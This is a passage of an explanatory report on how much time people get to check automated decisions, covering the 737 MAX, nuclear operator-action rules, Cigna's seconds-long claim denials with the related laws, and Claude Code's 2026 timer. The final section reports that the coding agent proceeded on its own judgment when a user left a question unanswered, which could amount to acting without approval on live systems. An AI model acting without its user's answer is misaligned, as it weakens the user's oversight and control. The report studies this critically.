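The redesigned 737 MAX has similar limits. By September 2020, the FAA had tentatively approved several design changes (Fortune, 2020), and in November it allowed the aircraft to fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The pilots no longer have to find the cutout switches to prevent repeated activations. Pulling back, which the Lion Air crews did within three seconds, is enough to keep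 control. The FAA also required simulator training that covers MCAS.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require safety assessments of the MAX and other airliners to cover every alert that could accompany a fault. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will respond. The Daily Herald reported that the FAA said it would review the recommendations. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require assessments that use realistic pilot response times.

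The law does not specify how to determine what is realistic. Clint Balog, who studies human performance in aviation, told the Daily Herald that better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience among airline pilots. For MCAS, such a test would have used ordinary airline crews and simulated a false sensor reading along with every alert it would trigger. It would also have needed to last several minutes, because both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column almost at once, but only one ever disconnected the motor.

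## Nuclear control rooms designed to give operators more time

Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots responding correctly within about four seconds. Nuclear regulators in several countries instead require designers to assume that operators do nothing useful in the first half hour of an accident. Automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long while the operators work out what has happened.

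### The 30-minute rule

Britain's version of the rule appears in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It covers *design-basis* faults, the ones that designers must show a plant can survive. If such a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, the safety systems should start automatically. They should also be able to run unaided for about 30 minutes. For example, they should have enough cooling water that nobody has to open another supply early in the accident.

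The 30 minutes begin when the control room's instruments indicate that the plant needs a safety system. Let D be the number of minutes the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, A the minutes the action takes, and L the latest moment at which the action can still bring the plant to a safe state. The designers may rely on the crew only if

max(30, D) + A < L.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew needs 20 minutes to decide what to do and 10 to do it. Analysts must still assume that the crew starts at minute 30 and finishes at minute 40, so the plant has to stay safe for more than 40 minutes without the action. The 10 minutes between the decision and the assumed start are a margin in case the analysts have underestimated how long the crew needs. If the crew needs 35 minutes to decide, there is no margin and the assumed finish moves to minute 45.

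The fixed 30-minute minimum stops designers from relying on operators just after an accident begins. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes then, when they are under stress and face many alarms that they do not yet understand. The figure was not calculated from the time operators need, which ONR acknowledges would differ between events.

International bodies have similar rules that differ in detail. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts time from the event rather than from the first indication, so its rule is less demanding if the instruments are slow to reveal the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR has no 60-minute figure; if the control room has to send someone to a valve, analysts allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis and then add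 the time for the call, the walk and the work.

ONR allows exceptions. The owner of an older plant may rely on operators acting within 30 minutes if it shows why automation is not reasonably practicable and why the crew will have enough time, with a margin for uncertainty. The alarm must be unmistakable and the action simple, and the crew must practise it regularly. A crane driver who only has to stop the crane may not need 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention and the right response is always the same. The rule does not apply to best-estimate studies of risk, which use realistic times, or to accidents more severe than the design basis.

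During the half hour, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to repair one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the plant's protection signals still require it. The rule protects against hasty intervention as well as slow responses.

### The American standard and a decision not to automate

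The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes a standard on the same question, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The first version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set time criteria for deciding whether designers could leave an action to operators or had to automate it. According to the scope of the 1994 edition, reproduced by GlobalSpec, the intervals were the minimum times a design had to provide before anyone could rely on an operator to act, and they should not be used as target times in procedures or training.

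ANS published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in October 2024. It sets out how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for "time-limited manual actions". It covers only actions tied to design-basis events or to the terms of the plant's licence, so, like the British rule, it leaves out the most severe accidents. The new wording puts more weight on showing that crews at a particular plant can meet a time limit, and on keeping that evidence up to date.

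The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring more automation, a question it first listed in 1978. After a pipe break, operators at some reactors had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand before a storage tank ran dry. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the assumptions behind a 1982 estimate of what automating such actions would achieve:

| Period | Share of actions left to operators | Operator failure rate | Automatic failure rate |
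|---|---|---|---|
| Early, under high stress | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Later, under less stress | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

By these figures, automation is 100 times as reliable as people early in an accident but only 10 times as reliable later, which favors automating the early actions first. But machines already carried out 90% of the early actions. Automating half of the remaining early actions and a fifth of the later ones would have removed only about 7% of the risk from operator error and cost $72 million across 143 plants. The commission's staff thought the ratio of benefit to cost could be 10 to 100 times too high or too low.

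The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, having chosen to make operators more reliable instead of replacing more of them. By then, plants had better operator training, simulators that matched their own control rooms, and new emergency procedures, and each had completed a study of its own risks.

### How the chance of a diagnosis improves with time

In the 1980s, analysts wanted to know how much an operating crew gains from each extra minute. Swain and Guttmann (1983) addressed this question with *time-reliability curves* in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which describes the THERP method. The curves give the chance that a control-room crew has still not correctly diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after the alarms.

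The screening curve is deliberately pessimistic. Analysts use it first to identify which failures could matter, then apply the nominal curve, which is meant to be realistic, to those failures.

| Minutes since the alarms | Chance of no correct diagnosis: screening | Chance of no correct diagnosis: nominal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

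On both curves, a crew has no chance of a correct diagnosis within one minute, which is roughly the time the Patriot crew had to judge the Tornado. On the nominal curve, failure is 100 times less likely at 30 minutes than at 10, but only 10 times less likely at 60 minutes than at 30. The curves cover diagnosis alone, so before looking up a value, analysts have to subtract the time the crew needs to act from the total time available.

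These percentages rest largely on expert judgement. The few measurements behind the method date mostly from the 1960s and come mainly from outside the nuclear industry. Confirming the lowest value, 0.01%, by experiment would be impractical, because researchers would expect only one failure in 10,000 simulated accidents. The curves agree well with the 30-minute rule, but they are too uncertain to prove independently that 30 minutes is the right length.

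### Time needed and time available as ranges

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, compares the distributions of time needed and time available for each accident instead of using one curve for every event.

The time needed includes everything up to the point when the plant reaches the required condition. If operators must cool the reactor to a certain temperature, it includes the cooling after they open the valves, which usually takes much longer than the decision. The driving experiments that timed a driver's first touch of the brake left out the equivalent period, when the car is slowing down. Analysts also have to include the time spent walking to equipment, confirming readings and getting the team to agree.

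The commission illustrates the calculation with a crew that has a median time needed of 20 minutes and a 95% chance of finishing within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95% chance of being under 35. Those figures leave the exact shape of the second distribution open, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed distribution of the time available | Chance that time runs out |
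|---|---|
| Exactly 30 minutes | 0.013% |
| Lognormal or gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

The Weibull distribution gives the highest figure because it makes unusually short windows more likely. Treating the window as exactly 30 minutes gives less than a twentieth of the lognormal figure. Although the margin averages 10 minutes, nearly all of the risk comes from the rare cases in which the crew responds slowly and the accident develops quickly.

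### Twenty minutes to start feed and bleed

The commission also works through an emergency at a pressurised water reactor. Steam generators carry heat away from this type of reactor, but their main water supply has stopped and the automatic backup has failed. As the generators dry out, the operators' remaining option is *feed and bleed*, which means pumping cold water into the reactor system and letting hot water and steam out through relief valves.

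The signal to begin is a low water level in the steam generators or a high pressure in the reactor system. It comes 7 to 25 minutes after the main supply stops. From then on, the estimates are:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the signal, understand it and decide | 0.5–2 minutes |
| Stop the coolant pumps, start injection, check the valves and open the relief valves | 7–9 minutes |
| Total time needed | 8–11 minutes |
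| Time available to prevent core damage | 18–22 minutes |

The crew has about twice as long as it needs, and the commission estimates the chance of running out of time at 0.005%. The chance of failing through some other mistake is 0.82%, more than 160 times as high. Missing the signal and carrying out the steps wrongly each contribute 0.3 percentage points, while misunderstanding the situation and making a bad decision contribute less.

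A crew with plenty of time can still suffer from time pressure if its instructions make it feel rushed. In this example, operators must perform certain steps of the emergency procedure "QUICKLY", so the analysts raised the estimated chance of an error in those steps from 0.1% to 0.3%. That increase is about 40 times the estimated chance of missing the deadline.

The low chance of running out of time depends on assuming that crews differ little in speed. In the example, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time needed is 0.12, but researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory obtained 0.28 from completion times recorded in industry experiments with control-room simulators. With that spread, the slowest 5% of crews take at least 59% longer than the median crew.

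The commission allows analysts to use the 0.28 figure when they have only a single estimate of the time needed. Using it here, with the same median of 9.4 minutes, raises the chance of running out of time from 0.005% to about 0.9%, slightly more than all the other errors combined, and doubles the overall chance of failure to about 1.7%. The example's 0.005% therefore looks optimistic, although the simulator times came from a variety of actions, and times for a well-rehearsed procedure may vary less.

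Other methods also give higher estimates than the commission's 0.82%. An older NRC method puts the failure rate for the same action at 2%, partly because it treats the available time as barely adequate, and ten comparable industry estimates have a geometric mean of 1.3%. THERP's nominal curve gives a failure rate of roughly 6% for the 12 minutes the crew has left for diagnosis after setting aside 8 minutes to act. That comparison is unfair to the crew, however, because the crew has already been following the falling water level when the signal arrives and does not have to start its diagnosis from nothing.

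### What simulators can and cannot check

Simulator studies support the long-tailed curve for the time crews need. They also show that a crew that is slow in the early steps of responding to an accident has less time for the later ones, so analysts who treat each action separately can overestimate the time available.

They provide much less support for the very low failure rates in the time-reliability curves. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues compared the estimates of ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, with how often operators failed critical tasks in simulator examinations. The comparison covered only the tasks that follow a diagnosis, so it could not validate the curve for diagnosis. Operators taking an examination also expect something to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift.

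### A crew that is sure of the wrong answer

A time-reliability curve falls steadily because it assumes that a crew without a diagnosis keeps looking for one. A crew that has settled on the wrong diagnosis may stop looking. If a share k of crews do this and never reconsider, and q(t) is the chance that any other crew still has no diagnosis at time t, the chance of failure is

k + (1 − k)q(t).

If k is 0.5% and q(t) follows THERP's nominal curve, the chance of failure is 10.5% after 10 minutes, 0.6% after 30 minutes and 0.51% after an hour. Most of the benefit of extra time comes in the first half hour, and even a whole day would not bring the chance of failure below 0.5%.

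In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor system. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators soon cut back the flow because a water-level reading led them to believe that the system was too full. They did not recognise that the valve was open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. Under the British rule, they should not have been able to reduce the flow during the first half hour while the protection signals still required it. That would have kept water in the reactor for longer, but the crew could have made the same mistake after the half hour ended.

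IDHEAS-ECA addresses this objection by counting a wrong diagnosis separately from a late one. Even under the best conditions, analysts start with a 0.1% chance that a crew misunderstands the situation, and extra time alone does not reduce it. To justify a lower figure, they must identify something specific that would prompt the crew to reconsider, such as a new alarm, an instrument that responds unexpectedly or a status check at a shift change. The commission warns that none of these prompts is truly independent of the original error, because people tend to interpret new evidence in light of what they already believe.

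After Three Mile Island, American plants adopted *symptom-based* emergency procedures, in which operators respond to readings such as a low water level without first having to diagnose the fault. In the feed-and-bleed example, the crew does not need to know why both water supplies failed. A misleading instrument can still make this approach fail, so the procedures require the crew to compare several readings. ONR says that available time "is never the sole, and may not be the dominant, influence" on how well operators perform.

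### Why a reactor can wait

Half an hour is feasible because the dangerous part of many reactor accidents develops slowly. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat in the fuel, at first about 7% of full power and less than 2% after an hour. This heat has to warm and boil away a large volume of water before the core is exposed, and designers can extend that time by adding more water. Designers of a missile battery cannot add time this way, because the deadline depends on when the incoming missile will arrive.

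Reactors also have a default response, shutting down, that is usually safe. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in and shut the reactor down if the power fails. If a false alarm triggers a shutdown, the owner mainly loses electricity output. ONR can therefore forbid operators to override a working safety system, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had to be able to stop MCAS because a false activation could crash the aircraft. Cars that stop when the driver does not respond fall in between, since a stationary car is a hazard on a motorway.

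These measures are expensive. The 1982 estimate put the cost of new equipment and installation at $250,000 to $500,000 per plant, for a modest extension of already extensive automation. Owners also pay for backup pumps, simulators and regular training for accidents that most crews will never see. These costs are easier to justify at a power station, where a single failure could contaminate a region, than in systems that make many small decisions.

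The protection is weakest in accidents that the designers did not plan for. Automatic systems may already have failed, as in the feed-and-bleed example, and operators will have practised such events only in emergency exercises or on simulators that model them poorly. ONR tells inspectors to treat any reliance on early operator action in these accidents with considerable caution. If the plant's owner cannot show that the crew would manage, ONR expects the owner to change the plant's design or operation.

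## Insurance claims reviewed in seconds, and legal rules on real review

Unlike reactor operators, doctors who review insurance claims after treatment face no physical deadline, because they are only deciding who pays. Yet over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica reported this in 2023 after investigating with The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff.

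### How the system denies a claim

The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure on a claim does not match the diagnosis, the software flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, for denial. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

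Cigna called this reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", which it approves automatically if they carry the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that its doctors could use PxDx to reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not prevent anyone from receiving care.

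Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, said no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to deny. The same list could speed up both approvals and denials, and the share of PxDx claims that Cigna approves is unclear.

The savings depended on fast reviews. According to former executives, a conventional denial passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna's staff estimated that adding a nerve damage test to the list would deny 17,800 claims a year that the company had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. If each denial had cost $200 to process, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the company expected to save.

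### What an average of 1.2 seconds proves

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so the denials took less than a third of one doctor's time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or 78 doctors working full time for those two months.

An average can hide large differences, and Cigna's doctors may have examined some claims carefully. But the average limits how many. If a share s of the claims received at least T seconds each, those claims alone add sT to the average, so

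s ≤ 1.2 / T.

The table applies this limit to 300,000 denials.

| Time needed for a real review | Largest possible share reviewed | Largest possible number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 36,000 |
| 30 seconds | 4% | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 2% | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% | 1,200 |

The calculation assumes that Cigna's records captured all the time its doctors spent. The records may be incomplete, since the former doctor's description works out to only 0.2 seconds per claim. Other doctors may have been slower, or the recorded time may have included something other than clicking. But the records would have had to miss 96% of the time spent for the true average to be 30 seconds.

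A long average would be much weaker evidence that the doctors had reviewed the claims. A doctor who spends ten minutes on one claim in ten and no time on the others averages a minute per claim. To find out whether the doctors reviewed most claims, an auditor would need the time spent on each claim and a record of which files the doctor opened.

### Matching codes and judging a patient's need

A short review does not show that a denial was wrong. If a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code, software can detect the mismatch in a fraction of a second, and a doctor's review adds little. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims, but ProPublica notes that their system does not reject claims on medical grounds. The lawsuit against Cigna involves both kinds of denial. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm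 in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains that the insurer refused some claims as medically unnecessary and others for reasons such as coding errors.

Deciding whether a patient needed a test takes medical judgement. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The software may have applied Cigna's list correctly, but it was a mistake to rely on a general list without looking at his symptoms.

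A medical director could not have found that mistake by looking at the flagged claim for longer. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as race and gender. What a reviewer checks matters as much as how long the check takes, as with the 20-second target reviews reported from Gaza.

Cigna could argue that doctors exercised their judgement when they wrote the list, so they did not need to do so again for every claim. That argument is reasonable when nothing in a patient's file could change the answer, but under many state laws a doctor is expected to consider the individual case. Maryland's insurance regulator said that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with its law if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software". California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", which its former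 insurance commissioner thought was hard to reconcile with a review lasting seconds. Neither phrase sets a minimum review time. A former Cigna official said some colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved the system.

An insurer can also check a list like this by reviewing a random sample. In the same 100 hours, Cigna's doctors could have spent five minutes on each of 1,200 randomly chosen denials, a sample large enough to estimate the share of wrong denials to within about three percentage points. ProPublica describes monthly scorecards that recorded how many PxDx cases each director cleared, but no similar measure of how many denials were correct.

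### Correction on appeal

A Cigna denial stands unless the patient objects. This resembles management by exception, with the patient as the supervisor. The patient has far longer than a few seconds to respond, but may not understand the reason for the denial or know that software produced it.

Few patients appeal. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Rogin, reporting for PBS NewsHour, cites federal data showing an even lower rate among all insurers. A later ProPublica report gives figures on prior authorisation in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare. In prior authorisation, the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay.

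| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PxDx, by Cigna's estimate | 5% | Not published |
| More than 49 million denials by US insurers in 2021 | About 0.2% | Not given |
| Prior authorisation in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | About 20% | About 80% |

The Medicare Advantage figures imply that patients successfully appealed about 16% of all those denials. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the figures do not mean that 80% of the denials were wrong. Nor do they show how often PxDx was wrong, since patients may fight harder for treatment they have not yet received than for a refund of a few hundred dollars. The 90% reversal rate often cited in discussions of insurance software comes from allegations about another insurer's system.

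An appeals process corrects a wrong denial only if the patient appeals and wins. Suppose that 30,000 of 300,000 denials are wrong, 5% of the wrongly denied patients appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Appeals would then correct 1,200 denials. If doctors caught 80% of the errors before issuing the denials, they would prevent 24,000. Wrongly denied patients may be more likely than others to appeal, but even if 20% of them did, appeals would correct only 4,800.

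A successful appeal can also take months. Another Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's case and upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. He then asked for an independent review and won it seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid. Most patients lack his medical knowledge, and many would presumably have given up after the first refusal.

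Relying on appeals saves doctors' time, and the insurer can fully reverse a denial. But the insurer keeps the money from every wrong denial that nobody appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said that from a cost perspective it made sense to "just deny them all" and see which ones came back. Because an insurer can profit from its errors, it has less reason to look for them than a Patriot crew, which gains nothing from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

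### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, but he let them amend it. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he let claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) go forward because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

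InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the plaintiffs could not pursue those claims because the judge agreed with Cigna that they lacked standing to allege that PxDx had denied their treatment. Their experience suggests that patients can have difficulty telling whether a particular system rejected their insurance claims.

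In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The two remaining plaintiffs want to represent other patients as a class.

Later that month, the two sides agreed on a timetable, subject to the judge's approval, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027, and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

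In its 2025 ruling, the court assessed the complaint, not the quality of Cigna's reviews. Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers have questioned its employees under oath. This evidence could help show what the 1.2 seconds measured and what the doctors could see when they signed.

### Four legal tests

Like insurance law, laws on automated decisions face the problem that a company can place a person between the software and the decision without giving that person time to judge. The table compares two rules from the EU, one from Britain and one from Colorado. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the Colorado rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026.

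| Rule | What it requires | Reviewer's time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Implied | Since 2018 |
| Test used by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office | Human involvement must be active and not "just a token gesture" | Implied | Now |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively | Implied | From 2 December 2027 for most listed uses |
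| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | A company claiming independent human judgement needs evidence that the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary" | Named, without a figure | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

The word "solely" in Article 22 could have let a company avoid the rule by adding a doctor who clicks "deny" and arguing that a person had made the decision. European regulators rejected this argument in 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

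Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions than the original Article 22, but it defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Under the British regulator's test, reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant information and be able to go against the recommendation. A doctor with 1.2 seconds and no patient file could not do this. Reviewers therefore need time to meet the test, but it sets no minimum.

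Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. A separate article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many cases a person may review in an hour. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

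A European version of PxDx might fall outside the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk in health insurance, but does not expressly mention private insurers' decisions on claims. A simple list of codes written by people also might not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of personal data whether or not it uses AI, so it would be the more relevant protection.

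### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's rules implement the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that the law applies when automated technology materially influences important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. The rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the company reviewed it before or during that decision.

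A company can rebut the presumption with evidence about its reviewer. Staney reports that this includes whether the reviewer independently examined "substantial information" besides the system's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. An employer can probably rebut the presumption if its manager interviews candidates and reads their work, even after seeing an AI score, but it cannot if the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose doctor sees only a software flag would have little evidence to offer.

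According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the August draft from the attorney general's office contained two competing standards for judging a reviewer's independence, and companies would have found the second easier to satisfy. The phrase "time reasonably necessary" can mean a few seconds for a missing code and much longer for a medical question. That is more sensible than requiring the same amount of time for every decision, but a company cannot be sure in advance how much time is enough.

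If a company does not rebut the presumption, the law covers its tool, but the decision may still be lawful. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes the example of a home insurance claim denied by software alone. The insurer's notice must state that an automated system was the "sole basis" for the decision and give the main reasons. The example does not require a person to examine the claim before the insurer denies it.

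Staney writes that under the adopted rules, the company must send this notice within 30 days. If the person asks for a human review, the company has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. These deadlines limit how long the company may take but do not guarantee any minimum time for reading the file. The August draft also provides for the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

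Colorado therefore still relies heavily on correcting decisions after they are made. A clear explanation and a direct link for requesting a review could encourage more people to challenge errors than the vague letter van Terheyden received. But if only 5% of people asked for a review, 95% of decisions would stand unreviewed.

Businesses objected to an October version of the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement would not bind the office later.

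The law takes effect on the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A view from DC*). But Colorado may not enforce its law immediately. Mills (2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*) traces the suspension of enforcement to a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April against the law's predecessor. Staney reports that the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

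### Why a minimum time is not enough

Regulators could replace these general phrases with a minimum review time, such as five minutes for every medical denial. This would be easy to check and would make 300,000 denials in 100 hours impossible. But a reviewer could open the claim, answer email for five minutes and then click "deny" without reviewing anything. A minimum would also waste time on claims with simple coding errors. In the alien-medicine experiment, by contrast, people had to answer before they saw the AI's advice.

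Reviewers with enough time may also lack the power to disagree. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists several wrong assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers always have the authority to decide. They may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. When an algorithm standardised British exam grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm, so more time would not have helped.

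The EDPS also rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. If the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume automation whenever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This recommendation is close to Colorado's presumption, although the paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

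Some of the EDPS's examples are less convincing. It presents the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly as overreliance on automation, but the Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions. A reviewer cannot meet this standard just by waiting, and an inspector needs evidence of what the reviewer did. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* reproduces student Kerry Thornhill's October 2026 comment on the Colorado rules, which asks for records of what human reviewers considered. Such records could show that a doctor opened the patient's file, but not that the doctor thought about it.

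Colorado also accepts evidence that a company has made a decision inconsistent with the system's output. Such evidence is useful but easy to misread. If a system is right 99% of the time, a batch of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer might have nothing to overrule. A careless reviewer could also overrule a few cases at random to look independent.

An insurer could test its reviewers more directly by mixing in claims that the software wrongly flags but the patient's file shows to be payable. The share of these that doctors approve for payment would measure how many of the software's errors they catch, and the share of correctly flagged claims they approve would measure how often they overrule it by mistake. A doctor who never opened the files could not tell the two kinds of claim apart, whether the review took 1.2 seconds or five minutes.

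## AI coding agents that continue when the user does not answer

In July 2026, Anthropic released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that continued without an answer if the user did not respond to one of its questions within 60 seconds. Cigna's software, by contrast, could not deny a flagged claim until a doctor clicked, even if the doctor had read nothing.

Claude Code is a *coding agent*, a program in which an AI model writes and changes software. The user describes a task, and the model requests a *tool call*, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The agent carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then requests another call. OpenAI, which makes a similar agent called Codex, says this loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call. By then, the agent may have changed many files on the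 user's computer.

### Questions and permission prompts

Anthropic describes two situations in which Claude Code asks for input during a task. Claude Code shows a *permission prompt* when it needs approval for a tool call, such as one that deletes files, and asks a *clarifying question* when it lacks information, such as which database to use for a new project.

If nobody answers a permission prompt, the obvious default is not to take the action. A clarifying question, such as which database to use, has no such default, because the agent has to choose one before it can build on it. Answering a clarifying question can also grant permission. If the agent asks "staging or production?" and the user picks "production", that answer works as permission to change a live system.

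### Sixty seconds in July 2026

The fullest account of the change is nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece that recommends no-code platforms as a safer alternative. It draws on developer Olaf Alders's 17 July analysis of the program's code.

In version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July, the program waited 60 seconds for the user to answer a clarifying question. It then sent the model a message saying that the user might be away from the keyboard, followed by "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." A countdown appeared for the last 20 seconds, and until then nothing on the screen suggested that the question would expire.

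If a user answered the first part of a multi-part question and then stepped away, the program submitted the incomplete answer and left the model to guess the rest.

Permission prompts and requests to approve a plan had no timer, so "auto-approved actions" in nocode.tech's title is an overstatement for anyone who still used those prompts. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For these users, a clarifying question could be the last time the agent stopped before changing something important.

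Anthropic did not announce the timer. According to nocode.tech, none of the 30 entries in the release notes for version 2.1.198 mentioned it. The notes did include a related change, which is still in the changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Agents working in the background would now finish a coding job by opening a draft *pull request*, a proposal to merge their changes into the main code, "instead of stopping to ask". Somebody still has to accept a draft before it takes effect, whereas when a clarifying question went unanswered, the agent guessed and built on its guess.

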